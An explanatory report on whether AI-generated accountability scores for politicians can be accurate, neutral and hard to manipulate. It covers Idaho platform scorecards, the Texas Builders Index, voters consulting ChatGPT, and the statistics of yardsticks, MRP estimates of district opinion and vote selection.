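# Can AI-generated accountability scores for politicians be accurate, neutral and resistant to manipulation?

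## What accountability scores are and how AI came to produce them

An accountability score is a number or grade for how closely a politician's conduct matches a stated set of voter positions. Advocacy groups in the United States have published such scores for more than fifty years, largely because legislators cast far more votes than voters can follow. The official vote list of the U.S. Senate (2026) had reached number 130 by 20 May, and it covers only roll-call votes, which record each member's choice by name. State legislatures also get through hundreds of bills in a session. A candidate can campaign as a conservative or an environmentalist, vote otherwise for two years, and expect most constituents not to notice.

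A scorecard is a published table of scores for the members of a legislature. Its compiler reads the members' records on voters' behalf and summarizes each one as a percentage.

### How people make a scorecard

The League of Conservation Voters (LCV), an environmental group, has published a scorecard since 1970. According to LCV's *Methodology*, experts from more than 20 organisations pick the year's most important environmental votes in Congress. A member's score is the percentage of scored votes on which they took the pro-environment side. A missed vote counts as a vote against the environment unless the member was away for a reason LCV excuses, such as medical leave. LCV (2026) published telephone scripts with its latest scorecard, one for thanking high scorers and one for expressing disappointment to low scorers.

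The foundation of the Conservative Political Action Conference (CPAC) does much the same from the right. Its ratings for 2023 drew on 76 votes in the House and 41 in the Senate. The Washington Examiner (2025) reported that House Republicans averaged 78% and House Democrats 2% for 2024.

The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a free-market think tank in Boise, works on a larger scale. *How Does the Idaho Freedom Index Work?*, by the foundation's president, Ronald Nate (2025), lists 14 questions that staff ask about each bill, including whether it grows government, raises taxes or adds regulations. The foundation uses the answers to rate the bill positive, negative or zero, and publishes the rating before the vote. A legislator's score is the share of their votes that were for positively rated bills or against negatively rated ones. The 2026 edition covered 430 bills, according to Idaho Radio's *Idaho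 Freedom Index 2026* (2026).

Few groups read that much. Idaho's main business lobby rates 10 to 20 bills a year (Gem State Chronicle, *Legislative Scorecards*, 2025). In Wyoming, an anonymous website called WyoRINO ranks Republican legislators by how closely they follow the whole state party platform. McFarland (2026) found in *Anonymous Site WyoRINO Ranks How Republican Lawmakers Are* that the site used 10 of the session's several hundred votes. A short list is quick to compile and may be enough for a group that cares about one issue, but it leaves out nearly all of the record.

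### What a language model adds

Ordinary software could add up votes, but a person had to read each bill and decide whether it fitted a principle. A language model, which is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to read and write language, can now do this too. Given a bill, a party platform and a rubric (written instructions on what counts for or against, and with what weight), it returns a judgement within seconds, so reading every bill in a session no longer requires a staff of analysts.

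AI contributed to political rankings before it took over reading the source material. In October 2024, Builders (2024), a movement against political polarisation, launched a weekly ranking of members of Congress using "AI-powered data analysis and machine learning". The ranking combined legislative records with recent posts and press releases. It rewarded policy discussion and passed legislation, and penalised personal attacks. A panel of commentators from both parties supplemented the data, though more recent scores rely less on such panels.

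### The Idaho platform scores

Idaho suits such a project. Republicans hold 80% of the seats in both chambers of its legislature, and as Deseret News' *2 visions of conservatism collide in deep-red Idaho* (2026) describes, the contests that matter are mostly primaries between Republican factions. Each faction claims to represent the real Republican Party, and that claim can be checked against the party's written platform, which convention delegates revise every two years.

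In February 2024 the Institute for Legislative Analysis, a conservative group, had already used votes to grade every Republican legislator in Idaho on the 19 articles of the state party's platform (Gem State Chronicle, *Idaho GOP Platform Ratings*, 2024). The Idaho Democratic Party counted 40 failing grades among the 87 legislators and took the result as a sign of how extreme the platform was.

Stop Idaho RINOs uses AI to rate bills. (A RINO is a "Republican in name only", an insult for party members whom the speaker thinks too moderate.) According to *The Value of Legislative Scorecards* (Stop Idaho RINOs, 2025), several AI systems independently compare the text of each bill with the articles of the platform. The group publishes their rating if they agree and marks the bill neutral if they don't. It did not name the systems in that post or say how many there are. It presented removing human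 judgement as the purpose of the method, so that nobody decides what a bill "really" means or excuses a vote as strategic.

The post was a reply to *The Role of the Idaho GOP Platform*, in which the state party's chair, Dorothy Moon, wrote that outside scorecards could be useful to voters but that the party endorsed none of them, including those that claimed to apply its own platform. She was "deeply concerned" about AI analysis of legislation, which she said could never replace "God-given human reason and discernment", especially in judging a person's commitment to the party's values. She also said that groups had too often used scorecards as weapons against fellow Republicans and bent their readings of the platform to serve a faction.

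Stop Idaho RINOs answered in December 2025 that somebody else has to rate legislators because the party does not. It responded to the complaint that scores are used as weapons by saying that if a bad voting record feels like an attack, "maybe the problem is the voting record". The group praised the Idaho Freedom Foundation's human analysts as the gold standard and said its own AI method was "not necessarily" better, only different, and a way to remove potential human bias.

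That last reply assumes the scores are right, which is the point in dispute. The claim about human judgement is also too broad. People at Stop Idaho RINOs chose the platform as the standard, chose the AI systems, and decided to count disagreement between them as neutral. They left the reading of individual bills to those systems. Requiring the systems to agree screens out some misreadings, but not one that they all share. Moon's objection has a weakness too, because it would apply even if the AI read every bill correctly. If judging commitment requires knowing a legislator's reasons, a human analyst with a list of 14 questions also falls short.

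When the scorecard came out, Moon also complained by telephone, "It looks just like the IFF scores," meaning the Idaho Freedom Foundation's. *Scoring the Scorecards*, by Tim Oren, a retired technologist and contributor to the foundation, offers some evidence from a similar case. It compares several Idaho scorecards statistically and finds that platform ratings from the Institute for Legislative Analysis correlated with the foundation's Freedom Index at 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. So a platform score can closely resemble the Freedom Index without being copied from it. Voters may also learn little from such a score that they could not already look up.

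Brian Almon, a conservative in the state who edits the Gem State Chronicle, was not persuaded. He used AI tools to build a page that lets readers compare eight scorecards side by side. In Gem State Chronicle's *New Feature*, he said he excluded "low-quality" scorecards, meaning those that score only two or three bills or use AI to generate scores.

### The Builders Index in Texas

Builders Bloc (2026), a new political nonprofit in Dallas, released the Builders Index in February, ahead of the Texas primaries. A voter enters a home address and gets a ballot listing every candidate in their districts, from statewide offices down to the State Board of Education. Each candidate has a composite score and a short summary of the behaviour, background and rhetoric behind it. The index labels high scorers "Builder", low scorers "Divider" and those in between "Toss Up".

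Builders Bloc also uses a language model, but the model reads legislative records, public statements, news coverage and social media activity rather than just bills. A weighted formula turns these inputs into one number. The criteria are also different. Builders Bloc looks for constructive debate, positive leadership, work across party lines, legislative effectiveness and responsiveness to constituents, and it marks candidates down for personal attacks. Almost none of this concerns where a candidate stands on issues such as taxes or abortion, so someone who votes exactly as the district wishes but is rude could be rated a Divider. The announcement included neither the weights nor the name of the model, so an outsider could not recompute a score from it.

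The group also spends money on elections. It used the criteria behind the index to pick four candidates for the Texas House, two from each party, and backed them with independent expenditures (campaign spending by an outside group). As a condition of its support, all four signed a Builders Pledge to govern "in alignment with the will of all the people I serve". Builders Bloc reserved the right to remove the Builder designation from any candidate who stopped acting like one.

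Scores have long influenced endorsements. AFSCME, a large union of public employees, tells readers of its scorecard that the scores are a key factor in its endorsements and contributions. Readers expect a union's scorecard to serve the union, but Builders Bloc offers its index as a nonpartisan voter tool while spending money to help elect four of the candidates in it. The even split between the parties guards against partisan favouritism, but not against favouring those four over their opponents, whom Builders Bloc also grades.

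### A score for one voter

The newest form has no publisher, and a growing number of voters get it by asking an assistant to go through their ballot with them. An assistant is a product built on a language model that answers or acts for one user, often after searching the web. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) followed Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours on the midterm ballot with ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant. Johnson told it that he usually votes Republican, but not for candidates of the Make America Great Again movement, and that he leans left on immigrants and refugees. ChatGPT then compared the Senate candidates on those terms. For the incumbent, Shelley Moore Capito, it listed support for stricter border enforcement and for particular laws. It had found less about her challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and did not fill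 the gap with standard Democratic positions.

Such a conversation need not produce a numerical score. Other voters told NPR that they had chatbots make tables comparing candidates for governor. In both cases the assistant acts as a scorecard, because it measures candidates against a set of positions and ranks them for someone about to vote. But there may be no fixed rubric behind the ranking, and Johnson called ChatGPT "kind of a people pleaser". The voter is also the only person who sees the result.

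### The five steps of scoring

All of these scores, whether a person or a machine produces them, go through the same steps:

1. Someone chooses a yardstick, the set of positions to measure against. It can be a party platform, a list of campaign promises, opinion in the district or one user's views.
2. Someone chooses the votes, or other conduct, that will count.
3. Someone interprets that conduct, deciding for each bill or speech whether it agrees with the yardstick.
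4. A formula adds the judgements up into a number or grade, including a rule for absences and unclear cases.
5. The result reaches voters, as a public table, a personal ballot or an answer in a chat.

In Idaho, AI systems took over the third step. In Texas, the language model must also interpret news and social media, which have no official list of what counts. Johnson supplied the standard for scoring and left almost everything else to ChatGPT.

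The choice of votes and of what to ask about them can affect scores more than the reading of the bills. CPAC gave Idaho's House Republicans an average of 92% for the 2025 session. On the Freedom Index for the same year, only 16 legislators across both chambers reached 90%, according to Idaho Radio. Both groups are conservative, but they asked different questions about different sets of votes, so their results could differ this much even if neither misread a bill.

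### Accuracy, neutrality and resistance to manipulation

A score is accurate if careful, informed readers would reach the same one from the same yardstick, record and rubric. Researchers can test this by having several people who know the yardstick rate a sample of bills without seeing the model's answers, then counting how often their ratings differ from the model's. The raters will also disagree with each other, and how often they do shows how much agreement can fairly be expected from the model.

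Oren's comparison offers a different kind of partial check. He mapped Idaho's House members by who votes with whom, then tried to predict each scorecard's scores from the map. For the Freedom Index, half of his predictions fell within 1.8 points of the real score. For the scorecard of the John Birch Society, a far-right group, some were more than 35 points off. A poor fit suggests that a score differs from how legislators vote in general, but the bills could still have been misread even when the fit is good.

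A score is neutral if identical conduct earns an identical score, whoever the politician is. A label-swap test checks this directly by scoring the same record twice, with only the party or the name changed, to see whether the score changes. Comparing the parties' results can't establish whether a score is neutral. CPAC's averages of 78% for Republicans and 2% for Democrats are what conservative criteria should produce when the parties vote differently, however fairly CPAC applies them. Equal results are also inconclusive, since the 2024 ranking from Builders gave each party the same number of places by rule and would have looked balanced even if the underlying scoring favored one party. A publisher who calls a score nonpartisan must also show that the criteria themselves don't reflect one side's politics.

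A score resists manipulation if it changes when, and only when, the relevant conduct changes. To test this, an evaluator can hold the politician's conduct fixed, have someone try to shift the score by planting web pages or rewording a biography, and record how many points it moves and what resources the attack took. The attacker can be a campaign, a rival or the publisher. Nate argues that his foundation cannot rig its index because it rates bills before the vote. This stops the foundation from adjusting a rating after seeing who voted which way, but it is weaker protection where everyone can guess in advance how politicians will vote.

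A score can pass one of the three tests of accuracy, neutrality and resistance to manipulation and fail another. If a model misreads two bills in a hundred and both mistakes hurt the same party, it is 98% accurate but not neutral. A model that labeled every bill "neutral" would treat the parties alike but give voters no information. A model might also read a candidate's social media correctly, regardless of party, and still be easy to manipulate, because the candidate's staff can write kinder posts without the candidate voting any differently.

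## Whose positions a politician is measured against

Suppose a Republican legislator from an evenly divided district votes to raise the minimum wage. The party platform opposes the increase, 58% of the district supports it, and the legislator never mentioned the subject while campaigning. A score based on the platform counts the vote against the legislator, one based on district opinion counts it in the legislator's favour, and one based on campaign promises leaves it out. All three scores can be accurate, so whoever chooses the standard determines much of the result before an AI model analyses any bills.

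### The party platform

Measuring a politician against a party platform requires only a public document and the text of the bills. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used a language model to infer positions from the 2024 manifestos of 15 UK parties. The researchers told the model to imagine being the party's director and to answer 1 if the party agreed with a given proposal, 0 if it disagreed or 2 if the manifesto left the position unknown. In the rare cases where the answer changed with how the document was split, the researchers read the relevant passages and decided for themselves. The finished table still has blanks because no manifesto covers everything.

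A scorer needs a rule for those blanks, and *Building an Archetype* (Chumacero, 2026) uses a sensible one. It measures members of Chile's Constitutional Convention against ideologies rather than platforms, but the method is nearly the same. A model reads a description of, say, a conservative or a social democrat, then predicts how that person would vote on each of 4,609 proposals from the convention. When the text is too thin to judge, for example because it mentions only a numbered amendment, the model records no position. A member's score is the number of times the member and the imaginary voter agree, divided by the number of votes on which both took a side.

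Blanks then neither help nor hurt anyone, but they do shrink the record. If a platform addresses only 60 of the 400 bills in a session, the score describes 60 votes, and readers should know that. Platforms also rarely rank their planks, so a scorer has to guess how to treat a bill that follows one plank by cutting taxes but violates another by borrowing to do it.

Scoring legislators against their party's platform favours those who think like the activists who write it, and those from districts that lean heavily towards the party over those from mixed districts. The standard seems fair for a candidate who campaigned on the platform. It is harder to defend for one who won after telling voters which parts of it they rejected. The Idaho platform scores do not appear to distinguish between these two cases.

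### Campaign promises

Measuring politicians against their own promises solves that problem, because each politician sets their own standard. The data are harder to collect, though, because someone has to list the promises and then track for years whether they are kept, mostly using sources other than the legislature's voting record.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, does this for the Labour government elected in 2024. That year, 75% of Britons thought that elected parties break most or all of their promises, according to Full Fact's *Government Tracker FAQs*. But people often dispute what a politician promised, let alone whether they delivered it. In *Our new Government Tracker is live*, Full Fact complained that several pledges came with no clear measure of success, including raising confidence in the police and achieving the highest sustained growth in the G7 group of rich countries.

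A tracker's results also depend on how it divides up promises. Labour promised not to increase taxes on working people, and therefore not to raise National Insurance (a payroll tax), income tax rates or VAT. Full Fact's *Government Tracker* splits this into four entries. In late 2026 it rated the general promise and the National Insurance part "not kept", the income tax part "unclear or disputed" and the VAT part "appears on track". It rated the promise to set up a National Wealth Fund as achieved, but the promise to give the fund £7.3 billion as not kept.

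Of the tracker's 95 pledges, 24 were achieved and 6 were not kept. Most of the others were unfinished. A publisher could truthfully report that Labour had achieved 80% of the pledges with a clear outcome, or 25% of all 95.

Language models have so far helped more with finding evidence than with reaching verdicts. *PledgeTracker* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a system built with Full Fact, searches the web for news about a pledge, writes follow-up questions, searches again, and arranges the events it finds into a dated timeline. A model then removes events that are only background. This step is needed because most extracted events don't help: when a fact-checker reviewed 1,559 of them for 50 pledges, only 27% were useful for judging progress.

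Full Fact used PledgeTracker on 68 pledges between June and September 2025. The two fact-checkers, who also co-authored the paper, agreed that 76% of the events it selected were useful, but it missed 45% of the events they considered useful. In a smaller comparison, it retrieved 68% of the useful web pages, against 15% for Google Search and 2% for GPT-4o with web search, which mostly returned pages from the wrong dates. These were 2024 models, and current ones would probably search better. People using PledgeTracker would still have to judge whether a half-funded company counts as a kept promise, because better search won't settle that.

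Full Fact also uses Google's Gemini to generate questions about the wording of each pledge, according to JournalismAI's *Full Fact*. The questions remind specialists that most readers may understand a term like "inflation" differently than they do.

*From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) presents a newer system that does attempt verdicts. It compares what Greek politicians said in parliament with the laws that followed, and classes each promise as fulfilled, deferred or contradicted. "Deferred" covers a common tactic in which an act passes but leaves the details to a later government order that may never come. A tracker that checked only whether the act passed would count such a promise as fulfilled.

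Promise scores favour politicians who promise little, or promise what was going to happen anyway. They also favour governments with a majority over opposition members, who can vote for everything they promised and still see none of it enacted. A scorer can correct for that by counting an ordinary legislator's votes instead of outcomes. Changed circumstances are harder to correct for. *Misleading through Inconsistency* (2025), a test set for detecting contradictions in politicians' statements, includes the example of the German Greens, who abandoned their long opposition to arms exports after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. This was clearly a reversal, but a list of promises can't show whether the party's voters still wanted the old position.

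### The opinion of the district

Measuring a politician against district opinion requires knowing what constituents think about each bill, and hardly anyone polls a single district on a single bill. National surveys have too few respondents in each district to measure this directly. The Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a very large academic survey, had 54,067 respondents in 2012, or about 124 per U.S. House district, which gives a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way. In 2009 it had about 31 per district, for a margin of nearly 18 points.

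Researchers get around this with multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which borrows information from similar people elsewhere. It works as follows:

1. A national survey asks people whether they support the bill and records their age, sex, race, education and district.
2. A statistical model estimates how support varies with those traits and between districts. Each district gets its own adjustment, but the model pulls that adjustment towards the pattern in comparable districts, for example those with a similar presidential vote. The fewer respondents a district has, the harder the pull. This is the "multilevel regression".
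3. The model predicts support among every type of person in every district, such as women aged 30 to 44 with a degree, including types the survey never reached there.
4. Census figures show how many people of each type live in the district, and the researcher averages the predictions in those proportions. This is the "poststratification".

As a simple example, suppose the model estimates support at 60% among graduates and 40% among everyone else. Its estimate would be 46% for a district where 30% of adults are graduates (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40) and 54% for one where 70% are. The two districts have opposite estimated majorities, though the survey might have reached only a few dozen people in each.

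MRP is usually more accurate than raw district averages, but its error varies from bill to bill. In 2013 the political scientists Matthew Buttice and Benjamin Highton tested it on a wide range of survey questions and found that, with samples the size of ordinary national polls, its accuracy varied greatly between questions. It is least accurate where a district is unusual for a reason the model doesn't include. For example, a bill to close military bases will be less popular in a town that depends on one, whatever the residents' age and education.

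An error in estimating public support affects a score only if it puts the majority on the wrong side. If the standard error is 4 points, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way, an estimate of 60% support leaves less than a 1% chance that the real majority is against the bill. At 52%, the chance is about 31%. A scorer who marks legislators wrong on bills that close is often penalising them for the survey's error, so close calls should count for less or not at all.

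In *The Delegate Paradox*, Ahler and Broockman used MRP to compare House members' votes with opinion in their districts on questions from six years of the survey. On average, Democrats voted with the district majority 69% of the time and Republicans 52%. Referendums offer a check on this kind of result, because in some American states citizens can force a public vote on a law the legislature has just passed. In *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, Matsusaka (2025) matched 4,192 legislators' votes on 33 such laws with the referendum results in their own districts, and found that legislators voted with the district majority 66% of the time. Referendums measure opinion on the law itself, after a campaign, rather than on a pollster's one-line summary of it. But there are very few of them, and people only challenge laws they dislike, so the figure for ordinary bills is probably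 higher.

Legislators sometimes vote against their district's opinion without knowing it, because they vote before anyone has measured that opinion and they often misjudge it. In some experiments, legislators who saw their district's opinion changed their votes.

Measuring legislators against majority opinion in their district suits those from one-sided districts, where the majority is obvious and usually agrees with their party. It is hard on those whose primary voters disagree with the district as a whole. It also doesn't account for how much people care. If 55% mildly favour a bill and 45% would lose their livelihoods over it, a legislator who votes no to protect the 45% gets the same mark as one who votes no without considering constituents' views.

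### The delegate paradox

Measuring the distance between a legislator and a district on a left–right scale takes less data than comparing them bill by bill, but it can give the wrong answer. The legislator's position on that scale is usually an ideal point, which researchers estimate from who votes with whom.

On a scale from 1 (far left) to 7 (far right), a voter who stands at 1 on taxes and 7 on immigration averages 4. A legislator who stands at 4 on both issues also averages 4, and so looks like a perfect match despite being three points away from the voter on each.

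Many people hold views like these. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, offered Americans seven concrete policies on each of 12 issues, numbered from most left-wing to most right-wing. On taxes, 43% picked one of the two most left-wing options and only 5% picked the middle one. On immigration, 42% picked one of the two most right-wing options and only 9% picked the middle one. Yet when Broockman averaged each person's answers across all the issues, most people scored near 4, the midpoint.

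The same thing happens to whole districts. A legislator who sides with the majority on every issue can look more extreme than the voters who make up those majorities, which Ahler and Broockman call the delegate paradox. They illustrate it with Adam Schiff, a California Democrat then in the House, and five of his constituents from the 2009 survey.

| Bill | Voters on the liberal side | Schiff | Hypothetical moderate |
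|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay lawsuits (Ledbetter Act) | 4 of 5 | Liberal | Liberal |
| Children's health insurance | 4 of 5 | Liberal | Liberal |
| Economic stimulus | 3 of 5 | Liberal | Conservative |
| Clean energy | 3 of 5 | Liberal | Liberal |
| Health care reform (Obamacare) | 4 of 5 | Liberal | Liberal |

None of the five voters took the liberal side on more than four bills. Schiff did so on all five, which puts him to the left of everyone he represents. The moderate fits in much better on the scale, but only by voting against the majority on the stimulus. Counting every pairing of a voter with a bill, Schiff agrees with his constituents in 18 cases out of 25 and the moderate in 17. (The paper puts the moderate's agreement at 64%, though the votes it lists work out at 68%.)

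An experiment by Ahler and Broockman suggests that voters value agreement on specific issues more than a similar general outlook. They asked people 27 policy questions and, two months later, offered 132 of them a choice between two invented politicians. One shared four of the person's stated positions but had an ideological score far from theirs. The other had a score close to theirs but disagreed on all four positions. Two-thirds chose the politician who agreed with them on the issues. Showing another group where both politicians stood on a liberal–conservative scale made no real difference. The politicians had no party labels or personal histories, so the result is weak evidence of how people vote in real elections.

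*What Would Delegates Do?*, a reply to this line of work, shows that the paradox is strong in districts that lean left or right and weak in evenly divided ones. So a legislator with an extreme record in a swing district can't justify it as the result of following the local majority on each issue.

Anyone building an AI score should therefore not ask a model how far a legislator's ideology is from the district's. A score based on that question would have rated Schiff lower for doing what most constituents wanted. Asking about each bill separately avoids this mistake but requires an estimate of constituents' opinion on every bill.

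### One voter's own views

A personal score compares a politician's record with one voter's positions, so it doesn't require a survey of other voters. Voting advice applications have collected such positions for decades. People fill in a questionnaire, and the application matches their answers to the recorded positions of parties or candidates. People used Germany's Wahl-O-Mat more than 21 million times in 2021. These questionnaires cover a few dozen topics at most, so when a politician's record has hundreds of votes, some will be on topics the voter wasn't asked about.

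An assistant could fill the gap by inferring the user's preferences from what it may already know, such as their age, town, occupation and months of earlier conversations. The case for this is that few people will answer hundreds of questions, and that what people do sometimes reveals more than what they say. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026), the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall argues that an assistant should instead take a user's values "as declared, not inferred". If a voter claims to care about fiscal responsibility, the assistant shouldn't quietly decide from demographic signals that they really care about something else. It should be sceptical of the candidates instead, and check whether their records support their promises.

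The statistics support Hall here. Guessing a person's view from their traits applies MRP to a single individual, but MRP works because it estimates the views of groups. If 60% of people with certain traits support a bill, that figure helps estimate support in a district where many of them live, but guessing that any one of them supports it will be wrong 40% of the time.

Models seem to rely mostly on a user's declared views when there are any. Hall and Sho Miyazaki created 36,300 fictional Japanese voters and asked several models which party each voter should support. Changing a voter's stance on one policy shifted the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing gender or region shifted them by 0.5 to 7. But these voters had clear positions on the issues, and a real user who has none leaves a model more room to guess.

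That also points to a difficulty for Hall's rule, because on most bills many voters have no position to declare. Hill and Huber (2019), in *On the Meaning of Survey Reports of Roll-Call "Votes"*, asked more than 9,000 people how they would vote on real bills, and gave some of them one extra piece of information. In a study covering eight bills, the gap between Democratic and Republican respondents was 26 points without the extra information and 41 points among those told how each party had voted in Congress. In another study, a summary of the official budget analysis, with no mention of party, reduced support by about eight points on average. Opinions shifted even on familiar subjects such as background checks for gun buyers.

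This is a problem for district scores too, since MRP starts from the same kind of survey answer. Voters can still have real opinions. Ahler and Broockman's respondents chose politicians in March who matched what they had said in January, which would be unlikely if they had answered at random. Many people have lasting views on whether abortion should be legal or taxes should be higher, but they are less likely to have one on a bill that changes depreciation rules.

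An assistant can leave a vote blank when nothing the user has declared bears on it, or it can ask the user for a position. One reader told Hall that most voters haven't thought through the issues, and suggested that the assistant question them about topics on which the candidates differ. This seems better than guessing, but the assistant has to describe the bill first, and Hill and Huber's results show how much a description can affect people's answers. If the assistant mentions that most Republicans voted yes, a Republican user may well agree, and the score will then partly measure party loyalty. Users should at least be able to see which positions they already held and which they formed during the conversation.

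A personal score also leaves out everyone else in the district. A voter whose views are in the minority will see a low score for a legislator who faithfully follows the majority. That score helps the voter decide how to vote, but it is a poor measure of how well the legislator represents the district. Incumbents with long records also give an assistant far more votes to compare with the voter's views, whether they agree or conflict, than challengers do.

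### Delegates and trustees

Every measure so far treats agreement with somebody's positions as good. Edmund Burke disputed this in 1774, in a speech to the voters of Bristol who had just elected him to the British Parliament. He told them that a representative owes constituents his judgement, and that "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". Burke thought Parliament should deliberate for the whole nation, and he saw no point in a debate among members who had already received their instructions. Political theorists call this kind of representative a trustee, and one who follows voters' wishes a delegate.

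Any fidelity score, however accurate, is open to the objection that legislators should act as trustees, who use their own judgment even when it conflicts with public opinion. If one legislator votes against a popular bill after learning in committee hearings that it would bankrupt the state's hospitals, and another votes against it to please a donor, both lose the same number of points.

Hanna Pitkin took a position between the two in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She argued that representatives must act in their constituents' interest and use their own judgement, but shouldn't persistently go against what their constituents want unless they have a good reason and can explain it. On this view, a low score is a reason to ask for an explanation, and it becomes a criticism only if the explanation is poor.

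Defenders of scores can also answer Burke that a score informs voters without binding anyone. Matsusaka's results strengthen this reply. When legislators' ideology conflicted with their district's opinion on a law, they followed their ideology 72% of the time, and Matsusaka found no reliable sign that a competitive seat or the prospect of re-election changed this. If so, voters get representation mainly by electing people who already agree with them, and a score can help them find such people without turning anyone into a delegate. Voters who prefer a trustee can use the same score to vote for the low scorer. Bristol's voters judged Burke for themselves, and he withdrew from the contest there in 1780 when it was clear he would lose.

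The reply is weaker when money depends on the score. A legislator who must stay above 90% to avoid a well-funded primary challenger is in effect being told how to vote, so Burke's complaint applies in full. Publishers could reduce the pressure by printing the legislator's explanation next to each vote they mark as wrong. This would also give voters the explanations they are supposed to judge under Pitkin's standard.

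## How votes are chosen and turned into a number

Once a publisher has a yardstick, the score itself takes one division:

score = 100 × votes that agree with the yardstick ÷ votes counted

A legislator who agrees on 14 of 20 counted votes scores 70. Most arguments about scores concern the denominator, because the publisher decides which votes to count and how to treat missed ones.

### Absences, weights and extra credit

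How a publisher treats absences can change a legislator's score. Suppose a legislator casts six of ten scored votes and takes the publisher's preferred side on five. If the publisher ignores absences, the score is 83 (5 out of 6). If each absence counts as a vote for the wrong side, the score is 50 (5 out of 10). The League of Conservation Voters now counts absences as wrong votes, but before 1987 it scored members on the votes they cast and then subtracted one to three points for each unexcused absence. Club for Growth, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, normally leaves absences out, according to its *2025 Scorecard Methodology*.

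The Sierra Club, another environmental group, published both versions for two members of the Texas House who missed votes in 2023 because of family emergencies. The same voting record gave Ed Thompson 25% in one version and 43% in the other, and gave Carl Sherman 57% and 70%.

Some publishers also give votes different weights. The score is then the points for agreeing votes divided by the points for all counted votes. If a legislator agrees on nine minor votes worth one point each and disagrees on a tax bill worth six, the score is 60 (9 out of 15) instead of 90. Club for Growth sets the points according to how important it considers each vote. The magazine National Journal used a statistical rule in its ratings of Congress, weighting each vote from 1 to 3 by how closely it correlated with others on the same subject, according to Invisible College's *Manipulating and measuring the political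 spectrum part 2*. This rule keeps the editors' opinions out of the weights, but it gives the least weight to votes that split Congress in an unusual way, even when they are important.

Other formulas count more than votes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *How They Voted Methodology* bases 80% of the annual score on votes and 10% each on leadership and bipartisanship. The leadership part includes whether members cosponsored bills, meaning they signed on as supporters of a colleague's bill. End Citizens United's *2024 ECU/LAV Action Fund Scorecard* likewise gives credit for sponsoring or cosponsoring bills that the group has endorsed.

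### Ten votes or a hundred

Take a legislator who agrees with the yardstick on 70% of all relevant votes. A publisher who draws a few of those votes at random will get a score near 70, but probably not exactly 70. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the true rate of agreement and n is the number of votes drawn. With p at 0.7, ten votes give a margin of about 28 points either way, and 100 votes give about 9. To halve the margin, a publisher needs four times as many votes.

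When scored on ten votes, this legislator has about a 15% chance of getting 90 or more and about the same chance of getting 50 or less. Two publishers could therefore each draw ten votes, read every bill correctly, and still disagree about whether the legislator is a loyalist or a waverer.

This is a good argument for using language models, because a model that can read every bill removes the sampling error. But legislatures pass many bills almost unanimously, and counting those votes raises everyone's score. If a legislator agrees with the yardstick on 300 routine votes and on half of 100 contested ones, the score is 87.5 on all 400 votes and 50 on the contested ones. Both numbers are correct, but either one alone would mislead readers, so a publisher could print both.

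### Who chooses the votes

The margins above apply only to a random sample of votes, and scorecard publishers don't choose votes at random. If a legislator agrees with the yardstick on 280 votes and disagrees on 120, a publisher can pick ten votes that produce any multiple of 10 from 0 to 100 as the score.

WyoRINO, an anonymous website that ranks Wyoming's Republican legislators, shows how much a score depends on which votes are chosen. As McFarland reported, its ten House votes in 2026 included one against a trade commission with Ireland, one against raises for state employees and one for counting ballots by hand. It left out a near-total ban on abortion that became law, a property tax exemption for long-term homeowners and a bill on gun rights, although the party platform covers those subjects too. Representative Martha Lawley scored 40%. That year she had sponsored a bill to let women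 sue anyone who coerced them into an abortion, but it did not raise her score. One of the votes that counted against her was for using the governor's budget as the starting point for negotiations.

Representative Tom Kelly scored 100% on two votes. He had left in the first week with a back injury, and the site excused him from the other eight. Kelly said people should take the score "with a grain of salt". The margin formula gives a perfect score a margin of error of zero, which is wrong for such a tiny sample. Someone who agrees with the platform 70% of the time would still score 100% on 49% of random draws of two votes.

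John Bear, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee and also scored 100%, conceded that the sample was small and arguably subjective, but said the results tended to match those of a more thorough website. He may be right, because ten votes can be enough to separate the two ends of a caucus, though not to rank the members in between.

Larger organisations are also selective. Club for Growth examined all 1,021 floor votes in Congress in 2025 and scored 36. It often tells members beforehand that it will score a vote, which limits its freedom to pick votes based on their results. However, it reserves the right to include any vote afterwards.

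Politicians shape the voting record before any publisher selects votes from it. Clinton (2006), in *Afterword for 'The Most Liberal Senator'?*, points out that they decide which policies come to a vote and whether to take a position at all. In Idaho, for example, the joint budget committee wrote one budget bill per agency until 2023, so a legislator could only accept or reject the whole amount. In 2024 it began to write two, one to continue existing spending and one for additions. Oren, in *Who Needs Scorecards?*, found that the group of House members with mixed records on spending was much bigger in 2025 than in 2023. He attributes this to the new procedure, which let members vote for the base budget and against the increase. A legislator's score could therefore change between those years without any change of opinion.

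### Why close votes make legislators look extreme

Advocacy groups tend to score close votes because those votes separate their friends from their opponents. In 1992 the political scientist James Snyder argued in *Artificial Extremism in Interest Group Ratings* that this choice makes legislators look more extreme than they are.

To see why, imagine legislators spread evenly along a line from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right). Each vote has a dividing point on the line, and everyone to the right of it votes the conservative way. A legislator's score from a conservative group is then the share of dividing points to that legislator's left. If the group scores votes of every kind, the dividing points cover the whole line. If it scores only votes in which the smaller side had at least 40% of the chamber, the dividing points all fall between 40 and 60.

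| Legislator's position | Score on votes of every kind | Score on close votes only |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 45 | 45 | 25 |
| 55 | 55 | 75 |
| 80 | 80 | 100 |

The legislators at 45 and 55 hold similar positions, but their scores on close votes are 50 points apart. Everyone above 60 scores 100, so a voter can't tell a mild conservative from a strong one. *NOMINATE and Political History Primer* likewise argues that groups' small samples of divisive votes "artificially polarize" the picture of Congress.

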